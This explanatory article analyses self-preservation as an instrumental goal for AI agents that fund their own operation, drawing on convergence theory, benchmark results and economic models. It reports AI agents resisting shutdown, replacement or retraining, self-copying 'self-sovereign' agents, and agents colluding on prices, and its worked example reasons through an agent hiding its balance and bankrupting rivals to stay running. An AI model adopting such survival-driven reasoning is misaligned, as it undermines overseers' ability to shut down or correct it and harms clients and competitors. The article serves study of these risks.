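# Self-preservation as an instrumental goal in AI agents that must pay for their own operation

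## Instrumental goals and agents that pay their own running costs

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Usually an operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can switch it off, pays its running costs. A few agents have to cover their own costs. Such an agent has a balance of money or energy that each action reduces, and it stops when the balance runs out.

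Well before anyone deployed language-model agents that had to pay their own running costs, computer scientists and philosophers predicted that a capable agent would tend to act in ways that keep it running, even if nobody asked it to and it placed no value on its own existence. Behaviour that makes an agent's continued operation more likely is usually called self-preservation. The term does not imply that the agent feels fear or wishes to live. The prediction rests on a distinction between two kinds of goal.

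### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent's final goals are things it wants for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are things it wants because they help it reach another goal, as a traveller wants a train ticket in order to see a friend. Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if it tends to choose the actions it predicts will bring that outcome about.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi. If he is right, we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goals from its intelligence. Its instrumental goals are easier to predict, because many of the same means are useful for very different final goals.

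The best-known early list of instrumental goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would model and improve themselves, express their goals as a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), guard that function against tampering, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use resources efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people file tax returns because failing to do so causes trouble that gets in the way of much else they care about, but nobody would normally call this a drive. Similarly, a program could pay its server bill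 because being shut off would get in the way of its other goals, without having any urge to survive.

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Omohundro (2009) argued very briefly for self-protection in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. A robot that someone has turned off plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own standard. Bostrom gave the argument a general form, which can be spelled out as follows.

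1. The agent has a final goal that extends into the future.
2. Some actions it could take later would make success more likely.
3. It can take those actions only if it is still running.
4. Between two plans that are otherwise alike, the plan that leaves the agent running therefore serves the goal better.
5. An agent that can see this, and that chooses plans by how well they serve its goal, will choose the plan that leaves it running.

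Survival first appears in step 3, as a means to the agent's goal, and it stops being one if any step fails. An agent whose whole task is to send one email has no later actions to protect. If an identical copy can take over, the goal no longer depends on this particular agent. An agent too limited to foresee its own shutdown does not reach step 5.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving any of several instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides self-preservation, his list includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning and knowledge, better technology, and more resources. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the thesis into a premise, that these instrumental goals are useful for most final goals, and a conclusion,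 that most agents will pursue them. It disputes the inference for agents with several final goals, because what helps with one of them need not help with the whole set.

Two of the drives, acquiring resources and using them efficiently, bear directly on money. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argued that the chess robot has reason to acquire computing power to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It also has reason to become more efficient early, because an improvement uses resources once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs. Under his "resource balance principle", a system should shift resources between its parts until one more unit would add equally to expected success in any of them. An agent that pays for its own computation would therefore cut back on background research whenever spending the same money on checking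 the finished work did more good.

Neither writer held that an agent would try to survive unchanged in every circumstance. Omohundro noted that a system that "becomes very poor" might accept payment to modify its goals so that they promote a marketer's products, since shutdown would be worse for its original goals than a partial change. Bostrom observed that acquiring knowledge and intelligence takes resources, so an agent with access to reliable advice may do without them. He also thought that investing in more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to gain them or that have rivals of similar power. An agent living on a small balance is often in this position. The two writers differ somewhat on copies. Bostrom expected that software able to duplicate itself exactly need not attach much importance to any one running copy, while Omohundro expected each copy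 to keep protecting itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

Current models show self-preservation, but at very different rates. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives a tool-using agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or pass its work to a replacement. They counted any act to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason, and found such acts in 26.4% of episodes. The rate was highest, at 69%, for decisions about giving up access or computing power. Across models, rates ranged from 64% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4% for its newer Gemini 4 Argon. Such a large drop between two models from the same company suggests that training can counteract the tendency, as Omohundro's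 definition allows, although the newer model could also have scored low because it recognised that it was being tested.

The threat in these scenarios is a person's decision. An agent that pays its own running costs also faces the threat of running out of money, which can happen without anyone's decision.

### The break-even condition

A self-funding agent must cover its running costs from its own income. These costs include model calls, tools, servers and fees. Providers usually price a language model by the token, the unit of text that the model reads or writes, so the agent pays for every document it opens and every line of reasoning it produces. Its reserves are whatever it holds to cover future costs, and it becomes insolvent when its reserves no longer cover those costs and it stops operating. The agent is under survival pressure if its conduct affects whether it becomes insolvent.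 An operator who tops up the account regardless of what the agent does removes this pressure, even if the budget looks tight.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the threshold for self-funding as an inequality, which in shortened symbols reads:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\geq\; I + T + S + F + W$$

The left side is the revenue R that the agent can expect over some period, such as a day or a week. The right side is the sum of its costs over the same period: inference (I), which means running the language model; external tools (T); rented servers and storage (S); transaction fees (F); and waste (W) from failed attempts and retries. The paper assumes cryptocurrency fees because an agent without a legal identity has trouble getting a bank account. An agent that meets the condition has reached the second of the paper's four levels. At the fourth level, a "self-sovereign"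 agent can also copy itself to new machines and rewrite its own methods.

A drawing in the March 2026 version of *Self-Sovereign Agent* shows an agent that earns 5 dollars online, for example by designing posters, and pays 75 cents in running costs. Suppose, for illustration, that each poster costs 75 cents to produce: 40 cents for model calls, 10 for image tools, 15 for server time, 2 for fees and 8 for failed drafts. The agent would clear 4.25 dollars per poster if every poster sold, but clients turn some work down. If one poster in five sells, expected revenue is 1 dollar per poster, still more than the cost. The agent breaks even at three sales in twenty. At one sale in ten, it loses an average of 25 cents per poster, and reserves of 10 dollars last for about forty posters.

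The inequality concerns averages, so an agent can satisfy it and still run out of money. If the agent that sells one poster in five starts with 3 dollars, it can make four posters before it needs a sale. If sales are independent, the chance that none of the four sells is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In that case the agent stops, even though its business would have made money in the long run. With 15 dollars, enough for twenty posters, the chance of stopping before a first sale falls to about 1%. Two agents with the same skills and the same final goal can therefore have reason to act differently because one has more money.

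Margins can be much thinner in practice. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or roughly ten cents a post. If tokens and hosting cost more than that per post, the agent loses money however much it publishes. Qu and colleagues were themselves unsure how close agents in general are to breaking even. The March version of their paper said that agents could cover their costs on a range of benchmark tasks. The April version instead emphasized that agents rarely completed whole freelance projects, and said that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and cost together. Both versions describe current agents as typically "resource-dependent", meaning that a human operator provides the computing and the tools.

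An agent that can pay its running costs may still not survive. If it runs on one host or depends on one account, whoever controls that host or account can stop it.

### Programs that pay rent

Software that pays for its own operation is a much older idea than the language model. A survey cited by CommerceNet, an electronic-commerce organisation, traces the concept to 1968, when the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland auctioned slots on a shared machine. Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed a full design in *Markets and Computation*. Their agoric systems, named after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place, are software systems that use market mechanisms. Each program controls its own information, access rights and computing resources, and other programs can obtain these only by consent, normally for a price.

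Miller and Drexler wanted a better way to allocate processor time and memory. Operating systems allocate them by fixed central rules, which Miller and Drexler expected to be grossly inefficient on large networks of varied machines. In their alternative, the owners of machines charge programs for processor time and storage, and the programs pass these charges on to their customers and may add a margin. To add value to the system as a whole, a program need only sell its output for more than its inputs cost, which is a simple form of the break-even condition. Prices also affect where programs are stored. Fast memory costs more than disk, so a program whose customers will pay for prompt service stays in fast memory, while one with little business does better to move to disk.

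A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), worked out how programs would pay for processor time and storage. Programs bid for slices of processor time, and the highest bidder runs next and pays the second-highest bid. Since a program that is not running cannot raise its own bid, bids rise automatically until they win. Storage belongs to landlords, who rent it out at rates set by auction. A program that others rely on collects retainer fees from them and uses these to pay its rent. A program that nobody uses or retains has no income, so it falls behind on rent and the landlord evicts it, which frees the memory. Eviction thus serves as garbage collection, the routine clearing of data that no running program needs. It also clears useless programs on several companies' machines that refer only to one another in a ring, which simpler methods fail to do. These programs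 have no outside customers, so they all run out of money and are evicted.

Insolvency in this design benefits everyone else because it removes programs that nobody will pay for. The programs don't need to be aware of it, and the default strategies that Drexler and Miller supply for starting a market cannot even take prices into account. A later proposal, *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, extended the scheme to programs that move between host machines, buying resources from the hosts and selling services to users. Language models add the possibility that a program reads its own account balance, foresees its removal and plans to avoid it.

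### Three sources of survival behaviour

An agent with a shrinking balance might turn down a job that would cost more than it pays. This refusal can result from instruction, inference or selection, so it does not by itself establish instrumental convergence.

An agent may preserve itself because its operator told it to survive, or to make as much money as it can. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect self-preservation to emerge mainly as an instrumental goal, but say people may also supply it on purpose, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they want to deal with something more human-like. If an agent is told to survive, survival is its assigned goal, not a means to another one. An order to make money is less clear-cut. An insolvent agent earns nothing, so staying solvent is a means to profit and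 counts as an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense. But the agent was told to pursue the same money it needs to keep running, and its behaviour under that one goal is poor evidence about what a wide range of goals have in common.

*Inference.* The operator assigns an unrelated task, such as translating a town's archives, and the agent learns that it will stop running when its balance reaches zero. It can then work out that it needs money to keep running and must keep running to translate the archives, so it should look after its balance. This is the five-step chess-robot argument with insolvency in place of the off switch. Only this case is instrumental convergence in the strict sense, because the agent itself derives the goal of solvency from a final goal that mentions neither money nor survival. The same reasoning would work if the task were winning at chess or computing pi.

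Selection can favor agents that cover their costs even if none of them has considered survival. Suppose a hundred agents with different fixed habits each run until their money is gone. After a year, the ones still running will mostly be those whose habits happen to cover their costs. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) illustrates this mechanism with political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly played a game of cooperation and defection. Two cooperators scored 3 points each and two defectors scored 1 each, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner 0. Axelrod also simulated what happens when points in one round determine how many copies of a program enter the next. In a population full of unconditional cooperators, constant defectors multiply at first. Then they run short of cooperators to exploit and die out, displaced by a program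 that cooperates on the first move and afterwards copies its opponent's last one. Nothing in that program represents its own survival. Miller and Drexler remark that evolutionary game theory needs no assumptions about motives, although it is natural to speak of a "survival motive".

Selection can look just like convergence, since both can lead agents with very different goals to behave alike. But Bostrom's thesis concerns the reasons agents have, while selection can spread a habit whether or not agents have a reason for it. Selection can also act through people's choices about what to build. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI systems. Instruction and selection can act together, as when an operator orders fifty agents to make money and deletes the least profitable each month.

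Experiments can partly distinguish the causes of survival behaviour. If the behaviour comes from an instruction, it should fade when the experimenter removes the instruction. If it comes from selection, it should become common only after unprofitable agents have dropped out, and it may persist in agents that cannot see their balance. If an agent protects its account because it infers that insolvency would leave its task unfinished, it should have less reason to do so once it learns that a fresh copy will finish the task.

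The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model's stated reasoning can diverge from whatever drives its actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore record the reasons agents give separately from what the agents do. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of characters who fight to stay alive, and Bengio and colleagues count imitation of people among the main ways self-preservation could emerge. A model might play such a character without being told to and without reasoning from means to ends. Researchers who only left the word "survive" out of the prompt would mistake this imitation for such reasoning. Promising the agent a successor is a better test, since a character afraid of dying would take little comfort from it.

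## A worked example: how a paying agent comes to refuse, bargain, invest and ally

This example returns to the agent whose operator has told it to translate a town's archives. Nobody pays for the translation, so the agent supports itself by summarising documents for clients. It starts with $100 in reserves. Its server and its nightly work on the archives cost $10 a day, whether or not it has any clients. Each summary costs another $2 in tokens, and the agent can write at most ten a day. The $10 bill is due each morning, and clients pay when they order. If the agent cannot pay the bill, it stops for good, and no copy takes over.

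This agent is hypothetical. The calculations below show what it would have reason to do, which may differ from what an existing model would do. If it protects its balance, it does so only as a means to its goals.

### Refusing work

On a day with no other orders, a client offers $2.50 for a summary. The agent owes the $10 either way, so only the $2 for tokens depends on its answer. Accepting cuts the day's loss from $10 to $9.50. Economists call the $2 the job's marginal cost, the extra cost of doing one more job. For an agent with a free slot, it is also the reservation price, the lowest price a seller will accept. The agent gains from any job that pays more than $2 and should refuse one that pays $1.50, however useful the summary would be to the client.

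An agent can lose money if it adds a share of the fixed cost to every job and refuses any job that pays less than the total. On a full day that share is $1, which makes the average cost $3, so the agent would turn down the $2.50 job and end the day 50 cents poorer than if it had accepted. The rule does more harm when there is less work, because fewer jobs share the $10. The average cost is $4.50 at four jobs a day and $12 at one, so the agent would charge most when it had the fewest clients.

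Average cost is the right test of whether the business can last. Ten jobs a day at $2.50 contribute $5 towards the daily $10 server bill, so the agent's $100 lasts twenty days instead of ten. The agent should take those jobs while it looks for better ones, but they don't pay enough to keep it running indefinitely. If it could switch off its server for a day and save the $10, average cost would also be the right test of whether to work that day. Running the server for ten jobs would then be worthwhile only if they paid more than $3 on average.

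A full order book raises the agent's reservation price. Suppose ten clients have each offered $5 and an eleventh offers $4. The new job pays more than both its marginal cost and the average cost, but the agent would have to drop a $5 job to take it and would end up $1 worse off. The reservation price is now $5, which covers $2 for tokens plus the $3 margin lost on the dropped job. That lost margin is the opportunity cost of the new job. When jobs differ in token cost, the agent should compare margins rather than prices, because a $7 job that uses $5 of tokens earns $2, while an ordinary $5 job earns $3.

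The agent should also account for jobs that might arrive later. If there is an even chance that someone will offer $7 for the last slot later in the day, keeping it open is worth $2.50, half of the $5 margin, so the agent should refuse anything below $4.50 until then. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot in a similar position. Another agent offers to pay it for a task nearby, and before answering, the robot can buy information from a third agent about whether the price is fair and whether a different request would be better. The information is worth its fee only if it might change the robot's answer.

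All of this assumes that a job affects the agent only through its payment. A first job that loses money can be worth taking if it brings in a regular client, and a profitable discount can be a mistake if clients who pay $5 hear of it. If the town clerk asks for a free translation of a deed from the archives, the agent may accept the $2 loss because the job serves its final goal.

The agent's balance has little effect on these decisions. It matters when payment comes late, because an agent with $20 and no other income will stop on the third morning, so $8 in thirty days is worth nothing to it. It also matters when the agent is too poor to risk holding a slot open. Otherwise, an agent with $10,000 would set the same reservation prices as one with $100, which is another reason why refusing unprofitable work is weak evidence of self-preservation.

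### Bargaining over the price

The agent's reservation price sets only the lower limit of a deal. If a client values a summary at $8 and producing it costs the agent $2, any price in between leaves both better off and divides the $6 of gains between them.

The standard prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, define the Nash bargaining solution as the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the status quo, meaning what each would have without a deal. For a price *p*, the agent gains *p* − 2 and the client gains 8 − *p*, so the solution is the price that maximises

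$$(p-2)(8-p)$$

The product is 9 at a price of $5 and 8 at $4 or $6, so the price is $5. When both sides simply want more money, the solution is always halfway between the seller's reservation price and the buyer's value.

Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions. The rule must leave no joint gain unused and treat bargainers in identical positions identically. Its outcome must not depend on the units used to measure either side's satisfaction, and must not change when options that neither side would have chosen are removed. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a simpler intuition for an even split, which is that the side with the bigger share loses more if talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

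Now suppose another client has offered $5 for the same slot. The agent's reservation price rises to $5, and the halfway point between $5 and $8 is $6.50.

Poverty has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent has $9, tomorrow's bill is $10, and no other client is in sight. A price of $3 would leave it with exactly $10. If the agent values staying in operation at $4, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, a deal that keeps it running is worth *p* − 2 + 4, or *p* + 2. The product (*p* + 2)(8 − *p*) is largest at a price of $3. With $100, the agent could have let this client go and the price would have stayed at $5, so the agent's poverty saves the client $2 on the same summary. Reserves therefore strengthen the agent's bargaining position even if it never spends them.

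The discount stops at the lowest price that would save the agent. If the agent had $8 instead of $9, a price of $3 would no longer be enough, and the product would be largest at $4. The discount also depends on the client knowing how badly the agent needs the deal. An agent short of money therefore has reason to hide its balance, which is difficult if it keeps its money in a wallet on a public blockchain.

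The $6.50 result is less secure than the $3 result. Binmore and colleagues model bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers, in which threats work only if the bargainer would carry them out. In their model, an outside offer affects the price only if it beats what the agent would get by staying. The agent was already going to get $5 from this client, so it would gain nothing by leaving for $5 elsewhere, and the price stays at $5. An outside offer of $6 would raise the price to $6, whereas the halfway rule predicts $7. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both predictions on human bargainers and found that the model's prediction performed well against the halfway rule's.

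The halfway rule does apply to money that the agent earns while the talks continue. If it fills the slot with $5 jobs while negotiating a long-term contract, its status quo is $5 and the right prediction is $6.50. Binmore and colleagues make the same point about strikes, where the status quo is what each side receives while the strike lasts. Unlike an outside offer, insolvency is not something the agent can decline. When the main pressure to settle is the danger that talks will break down, their model gives Nash's solution with the outcome of a breakdown as the status quo, which supports the $3 price.

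Haggling costs an agent money because it pays for every message. In a version of the model where each round costs each side a fixed sum, small differences in that sum decide almost the entire split. Suppose a round costs the agent 10 cents and the client, who is using a cheaper model, 4 cents. If the agent makes the first offer, it gets only 4 cents of the $6, and the price is $2.04. Against a busy person whose time is worth 50 cents a round, the same agent gets the full $6, and the price is $8. A self-funding agent is therefore not always the weaker party, though real negotiations are rarely so lopsided.

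Nash also assumed that the two sides were equally skilled. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. So an agent that expects to bargain often has another reason to spend money on its own capability.

### Investing when reserves are small

For $60, the agent can buy a tool that halves its token cost from $2 a job to $1. At ten jobs a day, it saves $10 a day and recovers the $60 in six days. At five jobs a day, this takes twelve days. Over a hundred days at ten jobs a day, the agent would save $1,000 in token costs, which illustrates Omohundro's point that a system has reason to improve itself early.

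But buying the tool leaves the agent with $40, which covers four mornings, so five days without income would end it. With its original $100, it could have survived ten such days. Whether the purchase is wise depends on how likely such a run of bad luck is, and the gambler's ruin problem gives a way to estimate this.

Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, considers a gambler who bets $1 at a time, wins each bet with probability *p*, and plays until the money is gone. Starting from *i* dollars, the probability of eventual ruin is

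$$P(\text{ruin}) = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{i} \ \text{ if } p > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{ruin}) = 1 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

To derive this result, let *r* be the chance that the gambler ever falls $1 below the present level. This happens if the next bet loses, or if it wins and the gambler later falls by $2, so *r* = (1 − *p*) + *pr*². The solutions are 1 and (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the smaller one applies when the odds are favourable. To lose *i* dollars, the gambler has to fall by one dollar *i* times, which has probability *r*ⁱ.

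With a 55% chance of winning each bet, *r* is about 0.82. The probability of ruin is about 13% when starting with $10 and about 2% when starting with $20. The notes apply the same formula to an insurer that earns $1 a day and occasionally pays a $2 claim.

The agent's days can follow a similar pattern. Suppose that on 55% of days it sells ten summaries at $4 and has $10 left after all costs, while on the other 45% it sells nothing and loses $10. With $100, it starts ten steps from zero, and its chance of eventual insolvency is 13%. Buying the tool uses most of its reserves and leaves it only four steps from zero, but each good day now adds $20. The same kind of argument gives *r* = 0.45 + 0.55*r*³, so *r* is about 0.53 and the chance of insolvency falls to about 8%.

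For a poorer agent the result reverses. The table compares the chance of eventual insolvency with and without the purchase.

| Reserves before buying | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 13% | 8% |
| $90 | 16% | 15% |
| $80 | 20% | 28% |
| $70 | 25% | 53% |

An agent with $80 or less should save first, even though the tool would pay for itself just as quickly.

These figures assume that good and bad days come independently. If bad days come in long runs, for example because a platform suspends the agent's account for a week, the drop to $40 is more dangerous than the table suggests. An agent with steady business can protect itself by waiting to buy the tool. Six full days at $4 a job bring its reserves to $160, so it still has the original $100 after the purchase. The delay costs $60 in lost savings.

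Poor prospects strengthen the case for investing. If only 45% of days are good, an agent that holds on to its cash instead of buying the tool is certain to run out eventually, however much it starts with. With the tool, a good day brings in twice what a bad day costs, so the agent can last. An agent that starts with $100 and buys the tool has about a 26% chance of failing, and even one that starts with $70 has some chance of lasting.

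### Gambling near insolvency

Suppose the agent has $5 left, owes $10 in the morning, and has time for one more job. An ordinary client offers $5, which would leave it with $8 after costs and still unable to pay. It could instead enter a writing contest, which would use $5 in tokens and give it a one-in-ten chance of winning $20. An entry returns $2 on average for the $5 spent, so an agent with $100 should stay out. The agent with $5 should enter, because it is certain to shut down if it takes the client's job and has a 10% chance of continuing if it enters the contest.

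A classic problem in probability has the same structure. As Shepp (2009) tells it, the mafia will kill a borrower who does not repay a debt, and the borrower's only way to raise the money is a casino bet with poor odds. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that the optimal strategy is bold play, which means staking everything at each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* compares this with timid play, which means making the smallest allowed bet every time.

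Which is better depends on the odds. If the gambler has $5, needs $10 and wins each even-money bet 45% of the time, one bold bet succeeds 45% of the time, while timid play, a series of $1 bets, succeeds only 27% of the time. This is because the average result per bet tends to get closer to the expected loss as the gambler makes more bets. If each bet wins 55% of the time, timid play succeeds 73% of the time and the bold bet 55%. The probability website Random Services has a proof that timid play is optimal when the odds are favourable. Low reserves alone are therefore no reason to gamble. An agent that has profitable small jobs and enough time should do them. It has reason to take long odds when its ordinary work loses money or cannot bring in enough before the bill is due.

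The argument also assumes that money left over at insolvency does nothing for the agent's goal. If the agent could give its last $5 to someone who would continue the translation, losing that money in a contest would set back the goal. If the agent can run up debts, gambling becomes more attractive, since its creditors would bear part of the loss.

Much of the theory of corporate finance predicts the opposite behaviour. According to Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan, the theory's central insight is that firms that have trouble raising money become effectively risk-averse and should therefore do more to manage risk. They add that the evidence does not support the prediction that such firms, for example small ones, are more likely to manage risk. Both theories can hold at different balances, because an agent with $60 and a profitable business has something to protect, while an agent with only $5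 to pay a $10 bill does not.

### Pooling reserves

A less desperate way to reduce the risk of insolvency is to share it by forming a coalition, which is two or more agents that pool resources, support one another or coordinate prices or votes. Suppose two agents have $100 each, and each faces a 10% chance this month of having to refund a client $150. Alone, each has a 10% chance of failing. If they pool their money, the $200 covers one refund, so they fail only if both refunds fall due. The chance of that is 1% if the two risks are independent. Pooling leaves the average cost of refunds unchanged but makes it less likely that the whole cost falls on an agent that cannot pay.

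The gambler's ruin formula shows the same effect. Two gamblers with $10 each and a 55% chance of winning every bet each face a 13% risk of ruin. If they pool their money and take turns betting, they start with $20 and their risk falls to 2%. If the bets are unfavourable, pooling delays ruin but doesn't prevent it.

Pooling helps much less when the same event can hit both agents. If half of each agent's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a price rise by the company whose model they both use, the chance that the pool fails is about 5%. If all of the risk is shared, pooling doesn't reduce it. Pooling can also raise the risk when one loss is large enough to bankrupt both agents. If refunds were $250 instead of $150, either refund would empty the $200 pool, and each agent's risk of failure would rise from 10% to 19%.

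Copies of one agent are natural partners, but they are likely to share weaknesses, and copies that work in the same way will tend to lose clients at the same time. Qu and colleagues outline three ways for copies to hold money. They can keep separate wallets, share one wallet set up by their developer, or keep private wallets and pay part of any surplus into a wallet shared with the developer. A single wallet pools the most risk. It also lets the developer stop all the copies by withdrawing the funds.

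Closer ties can also spread financial trouble. *When financial distress spreads like a virus* (2023), an article on research by the finance professors Claudio Tebaldi and Andrea Buraschi, reports that distress passes between firms through their business links, and that it spreads faster when firms interact more intensely. Tomašev and colleagues have a related worry that a crisis in markets where AI agents trade with one another could spill over into the human economy.

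A pool also creates incentive problems. An agent with access to shared money can make risky bets with it, keep the winnings and leave its partners with part of the losses. An agent that has just had a lucky month has reason to leave before it must pay for someone else's bad one. Without an enforceable contract, it will stay only if it expects future membership to be worth more than the gain from leaving now. Sellers who agree to keep prices high face a similar choice.

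### Price agreements

Suppose two identical agents sell summaries to the same ten clients a day, each of whom will pay up to $8 for one. If they compete on price, each has reason to undercut the other until the price falls to $2, the token cost of a summary. If both charge $8, together they earn $60 a day above token costs, or $30 each. Antitrust law usually bans explicit agreements to fix prices, but sellers can reach the same result without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market of rival AI-run vending businesses, agents have openly agreed on prices.

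Each agent is tempted to cheat. By charging $7.99 it would win all ten clients and earn almost $60 today. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, work out when the temptation is too strong. They assume that after any cheating both sellers return to full competition, so neither earns anything above cost again. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next period: a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today. If π is the total profit per period at the agreed price, a seller keeps to the agreement when

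$$\frac{\pi}{2}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\cdots\right) = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\delta)} \;\geq\; \pi, \qquad \text{that is, when } \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left side is the value of half the profit every day forever, and the right side is the value of all of it once. In the example, $30 a day forever is worth at least as much as $60 today if a dollar tomorrow is worth at least 50 cents now. The price and the number of clients do not affect this threshold.

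The threshold rises with the number of sellers. With *n* sellers, it is 1 − 1/*n*, because each gets a smaller share of the profit but could still capture all of it by cheating. At a weight of 0.6, two sellers can keep an agreement but three cannot. Slow responses also make agreements harder to keep. If prices stay fixed for a week, a cheat profits for seven days before the other seller can react, and the daily weight has to be at least 0.91. Sellers must also be able to detect cheating. An agent that sees only its own orders cannot tell a quiet day from a rival's secret discount. Finally, cheating is profitable only if the cheat can serve the extra clients. If there were twenty clients a day and each agent could serve only ten, both could charge $8 without any agreement.

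Investing in capability can undermine an agreement. If one agent buys the $60 tool, its token cost falls to $1, and it can still earn $1 a job in a price war that leaves its rival with nothing. Under the formula that Ivaldi and colleagues give for unequal costs, the weight this agent needs rises from 0.5 to 0.58 if the two still split the clients equally. A larger share of the clients for this agent would reduce the problem but not remove it.

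Likely insolvency weakens an agreement by making the future count for less. If there is a probability ρ in each period that the agreement will end because a seller stops operating, future profits carry a weight of (1 − ρ)δ, and the condition becomes

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this for firms that an innovation might drive out of the market, but the algebra is the same for insolvency. At a weight of 0.6, the agreement fails once the chance of insolvency exceeds one in six. Above one half, it fails however patient the agents are. The condition also applies to a financially healthy rival of the failing agent. If that agent fails, the rival gets the market to itself whether or not it cheats now, so the prospect does not affect its choice.

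For patient agents that can change prices every day, this effect is small until insolvency is close. With a daily weight of 0.99, the daily risk would have to be nearly 50% for the effect to matter. If prices stay fixed for a week, a daily risk of about 9% is enough.

Evidence from human firms also links financial distress to price cutting. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, studied 14 major airlines between 1985 and 1992 and found that those in worse financial condition were more likely to start price wars, especially if they had a lot of debt. Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback and Contagion through Distressed Competition*, describe a feedback loop in which a higher risk of default makes a firm less patient, which lowers the price an agreement can sustain. Lower prices then cut profits and bring the firm and its competitors closer to default.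 Dou, Johnson and Wu, in *Market Competition and Shock Propagation*, found that after local natural disasters, affected firms cut their profit margins by about 0.8 percentage points, and so did competitors the disasters had not touched. They attribute these cuts partly to weaker tacit collusion, but also to firms selling off stock and trying to drive rivals out.

The condition above treats the chance of insolvency as fixed, but an agent can use a price war to drive its rival into insolvency. Suppose one agent has $100 and the other has $50. At a price of $2, each loses $10 a day on its fixed cost, and the poorer agent stops on the sixth morning. By then the richer agent has lost $50, when it could have earned $100 by keeping to the agreement, so it is $150 worse off. But it now makes $50 a day after all costs instead of $20, so it recovers the $150 in five days. After that, it profits from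 the price war that was supposed to deter cheating.

*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) models firms whose financial strength changes at random and which never return after bankruptcy. Under certain conditions, including that no new firms can enter, sufficiently patient firms start a price war very soon and fight until at most one is left. The weaker firm would offer a large share of future profits for peace, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it became the stronger one. The stronger firm can foresee this, so it attacks while it has the advantage. In the standard theory patience helps sustain an agreement, but here it can destroy one, because a patient firm gives more weight to the monopoly profits that follow the war. One of the paper's historical examples is the New Jersey–Manhattan steamboat price war of 1824–1826, in which the Union Line, run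 by Cornelius Vanderbilt, at one point charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner. Its poorer competitor collapsed.

Potential bankruptcy can sometimes help an agreement. *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints* presents a model in which it raises the highest profit that tacit collusion can support, because the best agreement shifts production towards the stronger and more efficient firm. Even in this model, driving the weaker firm out is profitable when firms are patient enough.

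New competitors can have either effect. Ivaldi and colleagues find that easy entry breaks agreements, since high prices attract newcomers who charge less. In Wiseman's model, entry at a cost can help an agreement last. A newcomer might risk a price war against a single survivor but not against several firms, so each incumbent has a reason to keep the others in business. Software agents are cheap to copy, so new ones are more likely to break an agreement than sustain it, unless they need something scarce to enter, such as a good reputation with clients.

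A price war can eliminate a rival only if the rival can fail. Wiseman points to an American railroad cartel of the 1880s whose members could not be driven out, because courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business. An operator who refills an agent's account whenever it runs low has much the same effect. The richer agent then gains nothing by trying to outlast its rival, and patience again helps both agents keep prices high.

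## Formal arguments for and against convergence on survival

The archive translator in the worked example has reason to protect its balance, but it is one agent with one goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about most goals. Over the past decade, several researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis mathematically, and others have disputed how much the proofs establish. None of their models of AI agents includes a running cost, so each needs some adapting to apply to an agent that pays for its own operation.

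### Taking resources where the agent has nothing at stake

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a model universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions are available only if it commits resources there. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions. It can be indifferent to a region, meaning it values all the region's possible final states equally.

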